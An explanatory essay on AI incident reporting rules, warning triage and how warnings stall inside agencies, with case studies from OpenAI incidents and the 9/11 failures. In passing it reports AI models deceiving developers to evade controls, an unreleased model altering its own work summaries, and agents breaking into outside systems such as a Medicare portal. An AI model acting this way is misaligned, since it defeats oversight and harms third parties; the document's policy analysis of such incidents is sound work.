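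The 72-hour deadline was one of the most contested points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips. Early reports are often wrong, and the people writing them are also trying to contain the incident, which is a real argument for more time. Both states mostly address it by asking for only a short, plain description at first and letting developers amend their reports later.

### Whether near misses count

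California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly excludes near misses. Three of the four kinds it recognises require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

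Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover" OpenAI's recent incidents. Europe has a similar gap. The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the European code's categories cleanly, because it involved no obvious security breach and no measurable harm. CIRCIA's proposed terms also cover only incidents that actually jeopardise a system and have substantial effects.

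This is a serious omission for anyone who wants early warnings. A near-miss rule would cover the signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack, and those signs came while there was still time to prevent the larger incident. The objection is that such a rule would produce too many reports. OpenAI found 27 instances of a single unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A separate urgent report for each would have told officials very little.

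A sensible rule would give near misses their own, slower deadline. New York already has part of such a rule. Large developers there will have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and *SB 53* has a similar requirement in California. But a developer could summarize an assessment without listing the events that prompted it. Adding a list of near misses would be a small change. Developers should still promptly report any agent that has reached someone else's system, even if it did no damage.

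### One intake point or several

A developer whose model caused serious harm in California, New York and Europe could owe reports to at least three bodies, each with a different deadline. A single intake point would spare the developer from choosing where to report and would help officials connect incidents that look unrelated. It would also create a single point of failure. If the only inbox went unread for more than a day, as happened in the Medicare case, no other agency would have a copy of the report.

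A single report that goes to several agencies at once would probably work best. CIRCIA moves towards this with an exception for organisations that report to another federal agency, provided CISA has an information-sharing agreement with that agency. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

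Both state laws let officials accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as federal authorities receive it. California's reporting section has no such requirement, so the state could have to wait for the federal government to pass the warning on.

The reverse problem is more pressing, because a report made to California or New York may not reach the federal government. Officials in both states may share reports with other parts of government, but these sections don't require them to. California also tells its officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing. Even if a state emergency office receives a report about a model with dangerous cyber skills on time, CAISI and CISA might not learn of it. Reports from outside researchers may fare worse, because each state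 must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the least specific about whom to notify. Developers must report to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", so a company would have to work out whom to call during an emergency. Naming one office would be an easy fix.

### Protecting those who report promptly

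Developers that report their own failures give the government evidence against them, and they have reason to fear the consequences. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be preserved, according to The Next Web.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which protects companies' secrets and reputations. Neither reporting section lowers the penalty for a prompt report. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless company could then escape punishment for almost anything by reporting it. A better rule would reduce the penalty for a prompt report, keep liability for recklessness, and penalise silence after discovery more heavily than the incident itself. It would also measure promptness from the date of discovery, so that companies still have a reason to search old logs.

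### Reporting a capability before anyone uses it

All of these laws mainly concern incidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, developed a proposal for warning governments earlier, when someone finds that a model *could* do something dangerous. Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* sets out a version for Congress. It borrows from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before the public finds out. The maker alone can't fix a dangerous AI capability, so the warning has to reach others who can prepare for it. It would work as follows:

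1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be a developer's employee, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher. In the Federation's example, a company finds during development that its model can detect and exploit software flaws on its own.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator. The Federation suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The report would cover the tests, any safeguards and the computing power used in training.
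3. The coordinator sorts the report and sends it to the agency that leads on that danger. CISA would take cyber attacks, for instance, and the Department of Energy would take nuclear weapons.
4. The lead agency checks the claim with a standing group of other agencies, companies and civil society organisations.
5. The defenders act. In the example, CISA arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find their own flaws and patch them. The developer could also restrict access to the model.

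A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council. The Federation put the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

The main advantage of a report made during development is that it would give government more time. Open-weight models take about four months to catch up with a closed model after its release. An earlier report would add whatever time remained before release, while the developer still had the only copy.

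One objection is that officials would receive too many reports and miss the important ones. The Federation replies that the duty would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that it expects most early reports to come from five to ten companies. It also wants a standard format and agreed thresholds for what to report. This answer is fairly good for capabilities, because a model doesn't acquire a new dangerous skill every day. It would be less convincing if the same office also handled incidents, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour.

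Leaks are a harder problem. A central file of dangerous AI capabilities would be an obvious target for spies, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. The Federation proposes exemptions from freedom of information requests, which would keep the file from journalists and competitors but not from a hostile intelligence service. However, CSET argues that publishing information about capabilities lets civil society respond, and that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. Keeping a report secret for a fixed period, then publishing what is safe, would partly address both concerns.

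Companies also worry about liability. A report proves that the developer knew of the danger, which could count against the developer in court if it later released the model and someone was harmed. Sharing safety information with competitors could also raise antitrust problems. The Federation points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects organisations that share information about cyber threats from antitrust claims and some regulatory penalties. Similar protection for AI would remove one reason companies stay silent, but it should cover only the act of reporting and leave the developer responsible for what it does afterwards.

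The proposal needs updating. It relied on reports that developers had to make under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Federation had warned that a new administration might end those requirements. It also wrote that the models of the time raised no immediate concern, though its example has since come true with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned the public in April 2026 without any coordinator, so voluntary warnings can work. But they depend on a company being willing to give them, and CSET notes that companies may hold back for competitive reasons.

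### OpenAI's framework and its slow track

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. The framework sets the company's own rules for disclosing misalignment, which means model behaviour that departs from intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to do so. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI found out and what it will do next.

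Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may require notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

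The cases that matter most to governments therefore have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably would have too, since it affected a third party.

Some delay in publishing these cases is reasonable, since a victim needs time to fix the flaw and may not want to be named. Neither reason justifies a delay in privately telling the victim or a government, which could happen on the first day. OpenAI's framework is mainly a schedule for publication, and MeriTalk reports that the company was notifying affected organisations separately, "on a rolling basis".

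The way OpenAI notifies organisations may cause further delay. Under its policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software, OpenAI prefers to use security email addresses and private reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. These channels suit ordinary software bugs, but the policy may also explain why news of an AI agent's break-in reached Services Australia through an inbox for flaw reports.

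The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. One of the six incidents dated from October 2025 and another from April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the public learned of them about eleven and five months late. Even a 12-day target would be much faster, if OpenAI meets it. But the company can still decide that a case doesn't warrant disclosure, as it did with the wiki, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. OpenAI says it is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

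## Checking whether a warning is real

An official who opens a report about a dangerous AI system rarely knows whether it is true, and the harm may occur before anyone can find out. Triage means deciding whether to pass the report on before the facts are known. Passing it on risks a false alarm, which takes up senior people's attention and may lead to unnecessary action, while setting it aside risks a miss, in which the report proves true.

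### How likely a warning has to be

The choice depends on the probability that the warning is true (p), the cost of a false alarm (C_F) and the cost of a miss (C_M). Escalating costs (1 − p) × C_F on average, because the cost arises only if the warning is false. Setting the report aside costs p × C_M on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The probability at which an official should pass on a warning can be very low. Suppose missing a real threat does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, so the official should pass on even a warning that has a 97% chance of being wrong.

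Most reports won't reach even 2% without some checking. Suppose that 1 report in 500 is true, and that a quick check flags 90% of the true reports and wrongly flags 5% of the false ones. For 10,000 reports, these invented figures give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| False | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Of 517 flagged reports, 18 are true, or about 3.5%. That is above the threshold, so officials should escalate every flagged report, even though most are false. This policy leads to a loss of 599 units (499 false alarms at one unit each, plus two missed warnings at 50 each). The loss would be 1,000 units if officials escalated nothing and 9,980 if they escalated everything.

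Officials who follow the rule will look alarmist and bad at their jobs to anyone who judges them by their accuracy, because they will be wrong about 28 times for each time they are right. The Federation of American Scientists expected its proposed early-warning office to receive at most 1,000 reports a year. At that volume, the office's superiors would receive roughly one warning a week and a true one about every seven months.

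The threshold also depends on what escalation leads to. If the warning is false, a phone call to another agency might do 1 unit of harm, while ordering a developer to withdraw a model might do 25. If missing a real warning still does 50 units of harm, the threshold is about 2% for the call and 33% for the order. A report with a 3.5% chance of being true therefore justifies the call but not the order.

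A second check as accurate as the first could close that gap. A report that passed both would have about a 39% probability of being true, high enough to justify even the order. If the second check took no time, it would also reduce the escalation policy's expected loss from 599 units to about 215. On these numbers, it is worth doing unless the wait would lose almost half the benefit of acting on a true report. A day's wait could easily lose that much when there are only hours to act. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same account from a developer, the second adds very little.

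Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for AI warnings, but privacy reports give a rough guide to how rare serious cases can be. Services Australia logged 20,648 potential privacy incidents between July 2022 and June 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025). The agency substantiated 6,042 of them, and 144 were serious enough that the law required it to notify the privacy regulator. That is about 1 in 143 of the potential incidents, so the invented 1 in 500 is not absurd. However, many of these reports came from people who had noticed something odd in their own online accounts, and reports from AI developers would probably be true much more often.

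### Signals and noise

The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of why Japan's attack in December 1941 took the United States by surprise. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and officials had many pieces of information that pointed towards an attack. Wohlstetter called these pieces signals, and the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. For example, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu where ships were berthed in Pearl Harbor, but the request stood out only after the attack because Japanese agents were reporting on ships in other ports too.

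Her account cautions against judging officials by hindsight. After a disaster, investigators start from the report that proved true and ask why nobody acted on it. They seldom look at the hundreds of similar reports that came to nothing. Her account also suggests that collecting more reports won't help much unless the agency gets better at sorting them, since the additional reports will include false and irrelevant ones too.

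The difficulty of confirming warnings can be used to excuse too much delay. Some warnings are easy to confirm if someone asks the right question. In the Medicare case, a phone call to OpenAI would have been enough.

### What repeated false alarms do to people

Research on alarms suggests that a false alarm often affects how people respond to later ones, but the simple rule treats each report separately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises earlier work on workplaces where safety matters. Designers there set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, to miss as few dangers as possible, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less, respond more slowly and ignore more of its alarms, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon.

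False alarms may do more damage than other kinds of error. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 400 milliseconds faster, even though it was only 80% reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the sounds gave no benefit at any level of reliability. Hazards also appeared at a different rate in that experiment, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference.

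Field studies give conflicting evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But in *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that earlier false alarms had little influence on people's decisions to evacuate. They surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuations and then come ashore elsewhere.

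The difference may arise because people can follow a hurricane's approach for days and see why officials were worried, while a tornado warning often comes with no visible threat. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* found a similar pattern in Australian magpies, which soon ignored repeated alarm calls when no snake was in sight but stayed watchful when one was present. None of this research concerns officials reading reports about AI, but it gives agencies a reason to send the evidence with a warning and to explain afterwards why a false alarm was reasonable at the time.

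Fatigue could change the decision in the worked example. If each false alarm made superiors slower to respond to the next one, its total harm might be 2 units instead of 1. The threshold for escalating would then rise from 2% to 3.8%, and a flagged report with a 3.5% chance of being true would no longer meet it. Improving the check would be safer than escalating fewer reports. Halving the share of false reports it flags, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the chance that a flagged report is true to 6.7% without missing any more true ones.

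### Queues and missing specialists

A check that takes an hour of work can still take a week if the report has to wait in a queue. Waits grow sharply as an office nears its capacity. A simple mathematical model of a queue assumes that reports arrive at random and take varying times to check. In that model, if an office can check 20 reports in a five-day week and 10 arrive each week, the average report spends half a working day in the office. At 18 a week it spends two and a half days, and at 19 a full week. An office that copes well in a normal month can therefore fall badly behind when a new model prompts a flood of reports.

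Services Australia's privacy work shows how long such delays can last. The law gives the agency 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The Australian National Audit Office found that it handled only 46 of 170 confirmed breaches (27%) on time between July 2019 and June 2025. The auditors counted from when the responsible branch received the report, so any earlier delay was additional. In its own briefings, the agency blamed rising numbers of incidents. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the agency met the 30-day requirement in 2024–25, after several years in which reports from outside had been increasing. An internal audit in 2023 had also found that affected people were notified late, with "no clear or apparent reason" in the records.

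These figures cover privacy breaches, which a different team handles. Services Australia's cyber security staff confirmed the Medicare flaw in days. Even so, a 30-day limit would use up a quarter of a four-month window.

Office hours add further delay, as when OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread for about 36 hours. To avoid this, an agency needs someone on duty outside office hours who can recognise an urgent report and phone an AI specialist, but the specialists don't need to be on shift every night.

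Finding that specialist may be harder. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It found that CAISI, the national laboratories and a few other bodies had relevant staff, but their teams were typically small and overextended. Most of the expertise was in companies, universities and non-profits.

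Even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely took three to six months. One route lets the government share a specialist's salary with the home employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the specialists work. Another can bring in people from companies but bars them from work that regular employees already do. Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle, because AI researchers often hold shares or options in their employer and may not want to sell them for a few weeks of government service.

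Security clearances can take even longer. The Institute for Law & AI says a Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which rules out a large share of the AI experts working in the country.

An agency that began hiring on the day a warning arrived would wait at least about 90 days for a specialist, well past the day-65 deadline in the earlier example of a four-month window. Emergency hiring is therefore too slow even for the slower kind of danger, so specialists have to be available beforehand. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps of experts who have already been vetted and cleared, and contracts that keep specialists on retainer. Both would cost money in years when nothing happened, but much less than employing hundreds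 of specialists permanently.

Many checks don't require a security clearance. Officials could confirm the flaw in the Medicare portal, for example, without classified material. Clearances matter most when the warning comes from an intelligence agency, or when testing a claim about biological or nuclear weapons requires classified data. Agencies could save time by separating out the parts of a warning that experts without clearances can examine.

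### Evidence that only the developer holds

More staff won't help an agency check a warning if the evidence is on a company's servers. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined ten documented AI incidents and found gaps in the evidence for nearly all of them. The information most consistently missing was held by developers, including logs of users' conversations, the origins of training data and internal safety assessments. They think companies are unlikely to share this information unless the law requires it.

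Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese-linked group, which it called GTG-1002, using its Claude Code tool to break into critical infrastructure in several countries as part of a spying campaign. Anthropic had also built the model, investigated the campaign and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify the main claims.

The developer's information is incomplete too. It may see that a model has given someone dangerous instructions but not learn what that person did with them. Police or a health agency may see the harm without knowing that an AI model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, and it means neither side can check some warnings alone. An agency could save days by agreeing with a developer in advance which logs the company will preserve and hand over, and who there will respond to the agency's calls.

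### Criteria for escalating AI incidents

Officials could also save time by deciding in advance which facts justify escalation. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and rules from fields such as public health and finance. An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means bringing in other countries, "alert" means sending them information or offering support, and "discard" means leaving the matter to national authorities or the developer.

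| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | Discard if not. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and look for more |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue, since the proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's parameters, without confirmed containment? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to control or shut down a system? | Escalate at once if any answer is yes |
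| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy? | If not, go to criterion 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels on a five-level scale? | Escalate if so |
| 6 | Has harm reached two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm is confirmed in two countries, if containing it needs action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible. Otherwise alert if it is spreading across borders |
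| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if so |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that would have been severe, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Alert if so, otherwise discard |

For criterion 4, "recent" depends on what the incidents have in common. The window is about 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model. It is about 60 days if they involve a similar setting or group of users, and about 90 days if different models behave similarly, because those patterns take longer to notice. If officials counted these windows from the date of each event, they would miss connections to incidents that surface late, as the Medicare breach did.

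The GTG-1002 campaign passes criterion 1 because Anthropic was highly confident that its model was involved, and nothing excludes it at criterion 2. It doesn't meet criterion 3, because the attackers got no help with weapons of mass destruction, nobody took the model's parameters, and Anthropic stayed in control and disrupted the campaign. The assessors found no earlier pattern for criterion 4. The harm to infrastructure and privacy falls into recognised categories, which satisfies criterion 5a. The assessors rated the harm severe because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, so the case escalates at 5b.

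If Anthropic had caught the group before it broke into anything, the case would probably have produced only an alert. There would have been no harm to rate at 5b and nothing spreading, so the case would most likely have reached criterion 8. Under the criteria, help with biological weapons counts as an emergency before anyone is hurt, but a cyber attack mostly has to cause damage first. That choice is questionable because attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours.

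The rules escalated five of the ten incidents, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the future attacker, but the company judged that they fell short of its threshold and did not alert the police. The case fails criterion 1 because the AI was a possible source of warning and had not helped to cause the attack. The rules, correctly applied, therefore discard the kind of missed warning that an escalation system is meant to prevent.

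Continuous harms could set off an alarm that never stops. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because people use ChatGPT around the world, these cases would always meet the test for harm spreading across borders. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses rise above an agreed level. This would also limit false-alarm fatigue, but it needs a baseline, and developers don't yet all measure these harms the same way.

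### Fixed criteria or expert judgement

A duty officer can apply fixed criteria quickly, even outside office hours, without having to persuade anyone. Fixed criteria also make it harder to suppress an awkward report, and they give some protection to officials who have career reasons to avoid raising a doubtful one. Public health has used this approach for years. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without first debating how serious it is.

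Smallpox can be confirmed with a laboratory test, but many AI harms have no comparable test. The EU's AI Act counts some breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious incidents. A lawyer might need weeks to decide whether such a breach had occurred. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for such legal terms before an incident happens, and testing them in exercises.

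Applying the criteria still takes a lot of judgement, as tests by the team that wrote them show. The team gives two accounts of a case in which xAI's Grok model produced sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour. In one, the combined harm meets the severity threshold at criterion 5b. In the other, it falls short, and the case escalates at criterion 6 because it had spread across borders. The team also rejects a case of military AI targeting as out of scope, although criterion 2 excludes no field. If the people who wrote the criteria can reach different answers, officials in different countries will too. Because the same team chose and rated the incidents, the tests are better evidence of where the criteria fail than of how often they would be right.

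Under the proposal, officials should also start from the worst case when they don't know whether harm can be reversed. This is sensible for a single incident, because downgrading it too early could permanently close off options. But applying the rule to every report would defeat triage. In the worked example, if officials assigned every possible miss a loss of 5,000 units instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 0.02%. Even the reports that the first check had not flagged would just exceed it, so the office would have to escalate all 10,000 reports.

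Experts are better than fixed criteria at recognising a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, and at dismissing a report that meets the wording of a criterion but makes no technical sense. They are also scarce, inconsistent and sometimes biased in the same direction. The best arrangement is probably to use fixed criteria as a minimum, so that staff immediately escalate any report that meets one, note how likely it is to be true, and keep checking it. Experts can escalate other reports on their own judgement, but holding back a report that meets a criterion should require a second person's agreement and a written reason. This makes it easier to escalate a report than to hold it back, which is right as long as missing a real warning does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

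Some reports will still be too uncertain to escalate but too serious to discard. One of the ten incidents was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had established whether the accused had used AI. Under the criteria, this report would be discarded, but it would have been escalated immediately if AI had been confirmed to have helped make the poison. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Such cases do need one, provided that each has a named owner and a deadline for a decision, since otherwise a hold could become a way of quietly discarding a warning.

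## Why warnings slow down on the way up an agency

A warning usually has to pass through supervisors, lawyers and senior staff before it reaches someone with the power to act. Any of these intermediaries can delay it, soften it or forget it. In the Medicare case, news of a confirmed flaw took four days to get from the Australian Cyber Security Centre to the Prime Minister's office, even though apparently no one objected to passing it on.

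Economists, psychologists and political scientists have proposed several causes for delays like this, most of which involve incentives. But in one of the best-documented cases, at the FBI in 2001, overwork and the lack of anyone responsible for answering probably mattered more.

### Losing a warning level by level

The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared communication inside an agency to whispering a message down a line of people. In his book *Bureaucracy*, as quoted by Econlib, he wrote that error would grow "exponentially" with the number of people and the complexity of the message. Warnings about AI are often complex because a test result means little without the test conditions, which a busy supervisor is likely to cut first.

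Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that the errors are also biased. Officials slant what they tell their superiors, and the distortion tends to build up from level to level. The people at the top can end up with a view that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

An agency with many levels can lose most true warnings even if no official is especially careless. If a warning has to pass six levels, and officials at each level pass on 80% of the true warnings they receive, only about 26% (0.8⁶) reach the top.

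| Arrangement | True warnings that reach the top |
|---|---|
| Six levels, each passing on 80% | 26% |
| Three levels, each passing on 80% | 51% |
| Six levels, each passing on 90% | 53% |
| Two independent channels, each with six levels passing on 80% | 46% |

With these invented figures, halving the losses at every level helps about as much as removing three levels. A second channel helps slightly less but may be easier to set up than a reorganisation.

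Real levels are not independent, however. Officials take cues from each other, so once a respected supervisor has vouched for a warning, the next few people may pass it on with little scrutiny. They also answer to the same leaders, so they tend to hold back the same warnings. Suppose officials at each level pass on 95% of the warnings their leaders would welcome and 65% of the unwelcome ones, and that true warnings divide equally between the two. The average of the two rates is still 80%, and the share of true warnings that reach the top rises to 41%, but that includes 74% of the welcome warnings and only 8% of the unwelcome ones. A second channel with the same pass rates would raise that 8% to just 15%, so adding one helps much more if the people in it answer to someone else.

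Leaked emails from China provide unusually direct evidence of filtering. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) used them to study a prefecture's propaganda department, which monitored citizens' online complaints. The department's 643 reports covered 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014, and Pan and Chen compared what it sent up to the province with what it kept inside the prefecture. The department was less likely to send up complaints that accused the prefecture's government of wrongdoing than complaints about issues such as pollution or schools. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties with personal ties to the prefecture's leaders, while reporting those against counties without such ties. It mostly omitted information and seldom made anything up, which makes this kind of distortion hard to punish.

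The study covers one prefecture in an authoritarian state, and corruption gives officials an obvious reason to hide a complaint. Officials usually have no such reason to hide a report about a dangerous AI model, unless it also exposes a mistake by their own agency.

### Bad news and silence

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they did nothing to cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their 1970 experiment, students took a phone message telling another participant to call home about good or bad news. They passed on the good news more readily and more fully. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, such as an obvious punishment for the messenger or a history between the two people.

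The effect also occurs when the messenger doesn't know the recipient. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (Levine and Frank, 1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

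Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), an experiment with 330 women in pairs, fits the idea that messengers are protecting how they look to others. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, with 309 participants, points instead to a private fear of upsetting the recipient. In that experiment, people were just as reluctant by email or text as face to face, so an online reporting form may not help much. None of the participants in these experiments had a duty to report anything, so the effect could well be weaker for an official whose job is to deliver bad news.

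In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken applied a similar idea to whole organisations. They argued that employees stop raising problems when they come to believe that speaking up is pointless or risky, and that managers who dislike criticism encourage this belief. This could plausibly explain why a whole office might know about a problem that its head doesn't, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. In *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (2015), Reitzig and Maciejovsky wrote that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upward.

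### Blame, turf and what leaders want

A false alarm can usually be traced to one person, such as the official whose email led a minister to cancel a trip. Responsibility for missing a real risk is usually shared by many people, each of whom can say that someone else had the same information. In the earlier worked example, the agency did best by escalating any warning with more than a 2% chance of being true. An official who expects equal blame for either mistake would wait until the chance reached 50%.

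An argument inside the FBI in August 2001 shows the pressure on people who raise alarms. The Minneapolis office was investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with extremist views who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. According to the 9/11 Commission, an agent at headquarters complained that Minneapolis had worded a request in a way meant to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was exactly his intent, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters agent told him that wasn't going to happen.

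This exchange is evidence of irritation with an alarm, which isn't quite the same as fear of blame. The incentive can also reverse after a notorious failure to catch a threat, when officials pass every warning up to protect themselves. Pan and Chen suggest that a superior who lacks the resources to monitor subordinates properly may choose not to try, then plead ignorance and blame them if a scandal breaks.

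Agencies also protect their territory and their reputations. Downs thought that the boundaries between agencies' responsibilities were always unclear, and that officials would either fight over them or avoid a fight by ignoring each other's work. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his study of the US Food and Drug Administration, that much of a regulator's power comes from its reputation, which it works hard to protect. An agency that had tested an AI model and found no serious danger might be slow to pass on a later report that the model was dangerous. This is a prediction from Carpenter's theory, and his evidence comes from the regulation of medicines.

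In the Moussaoui case, deferring to another agency did as much harm as fighting over territory might have. Aides briefed the CIA's director, George Tenet, about Moussaoui on August 23, eight days after the FBI began investigating him. Tenet regarded it as an FBI case and didn't raise it with the FBI or the White House. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed the FBI's own acting director before the attacks.

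Leaders' known preferences affect what subordinates tell them, even if the leaders never ask anyone to hide anything. Tullock argued that pleasing the supervisor counts for more in government, because supervisors there can't judge staff by what they add to profits, as private companies partly can. If a minister has spent a year seeking investment from an AI developer, staff can guess that a warning about its model will be unwelcome. The support for this cause is mostly theoretical, though the Chinese emails are consistent with it.

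### Secrecy rules and sign-off

Secrecy rules can stop a warning even when everyone involved wants to share it. In June 2001 an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*. She showed them photographs that included Khalid al Mihdhar, who later became one of the September 11 hijackers. She had read intelligence reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility, but didn't mention them because there were restrictions on sharing them with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar held a US visa. Nobody asked him about it, and he didn't volunteer it because he believed he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar flew to New York the next month, on July 4.

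Misunderstanding the rules did at least as much damage as the rules themselves. When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar in late August, the analyst told one of the *Cole* agents that he couldn't take part because he was a criminal investigator. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to another agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, with 30 days to respond. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused, and that the *Cole* agent could have joined the search under the existing *Cole* case. The agency that owned the intelligence had already approved sharing it with him.

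Legal review slows a warning, and the prospect of it can discourage people from writing one. The main evidence is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information Prior to the September 11 Attacks* (2005). Sending a memo to every FBI field office required approval from several managers and the director, which normally took several weeks. A supervisor in New York also blocked a proposed report on signs that al Qaeda was planning an attack, because defence lawyers might later have obtained it in a prosecution. That worry was legitimate, but the supervisor gave it priority over warning of a possible attack.

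Press officers can also delay a warning while they decide what to say if it leaks. The evidence for this is much weaker, and in the Medicare case, worry about publicity may even have sped up some briefings.

### The Phoenix memo

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote in a memo that an unusual number of people the FBI was investigating had studied at civil aviation schools in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students there. He recommended that headquarters list such schools, contact them, ask other intelligence agencies what they knew, and seek access to the students' visa information.

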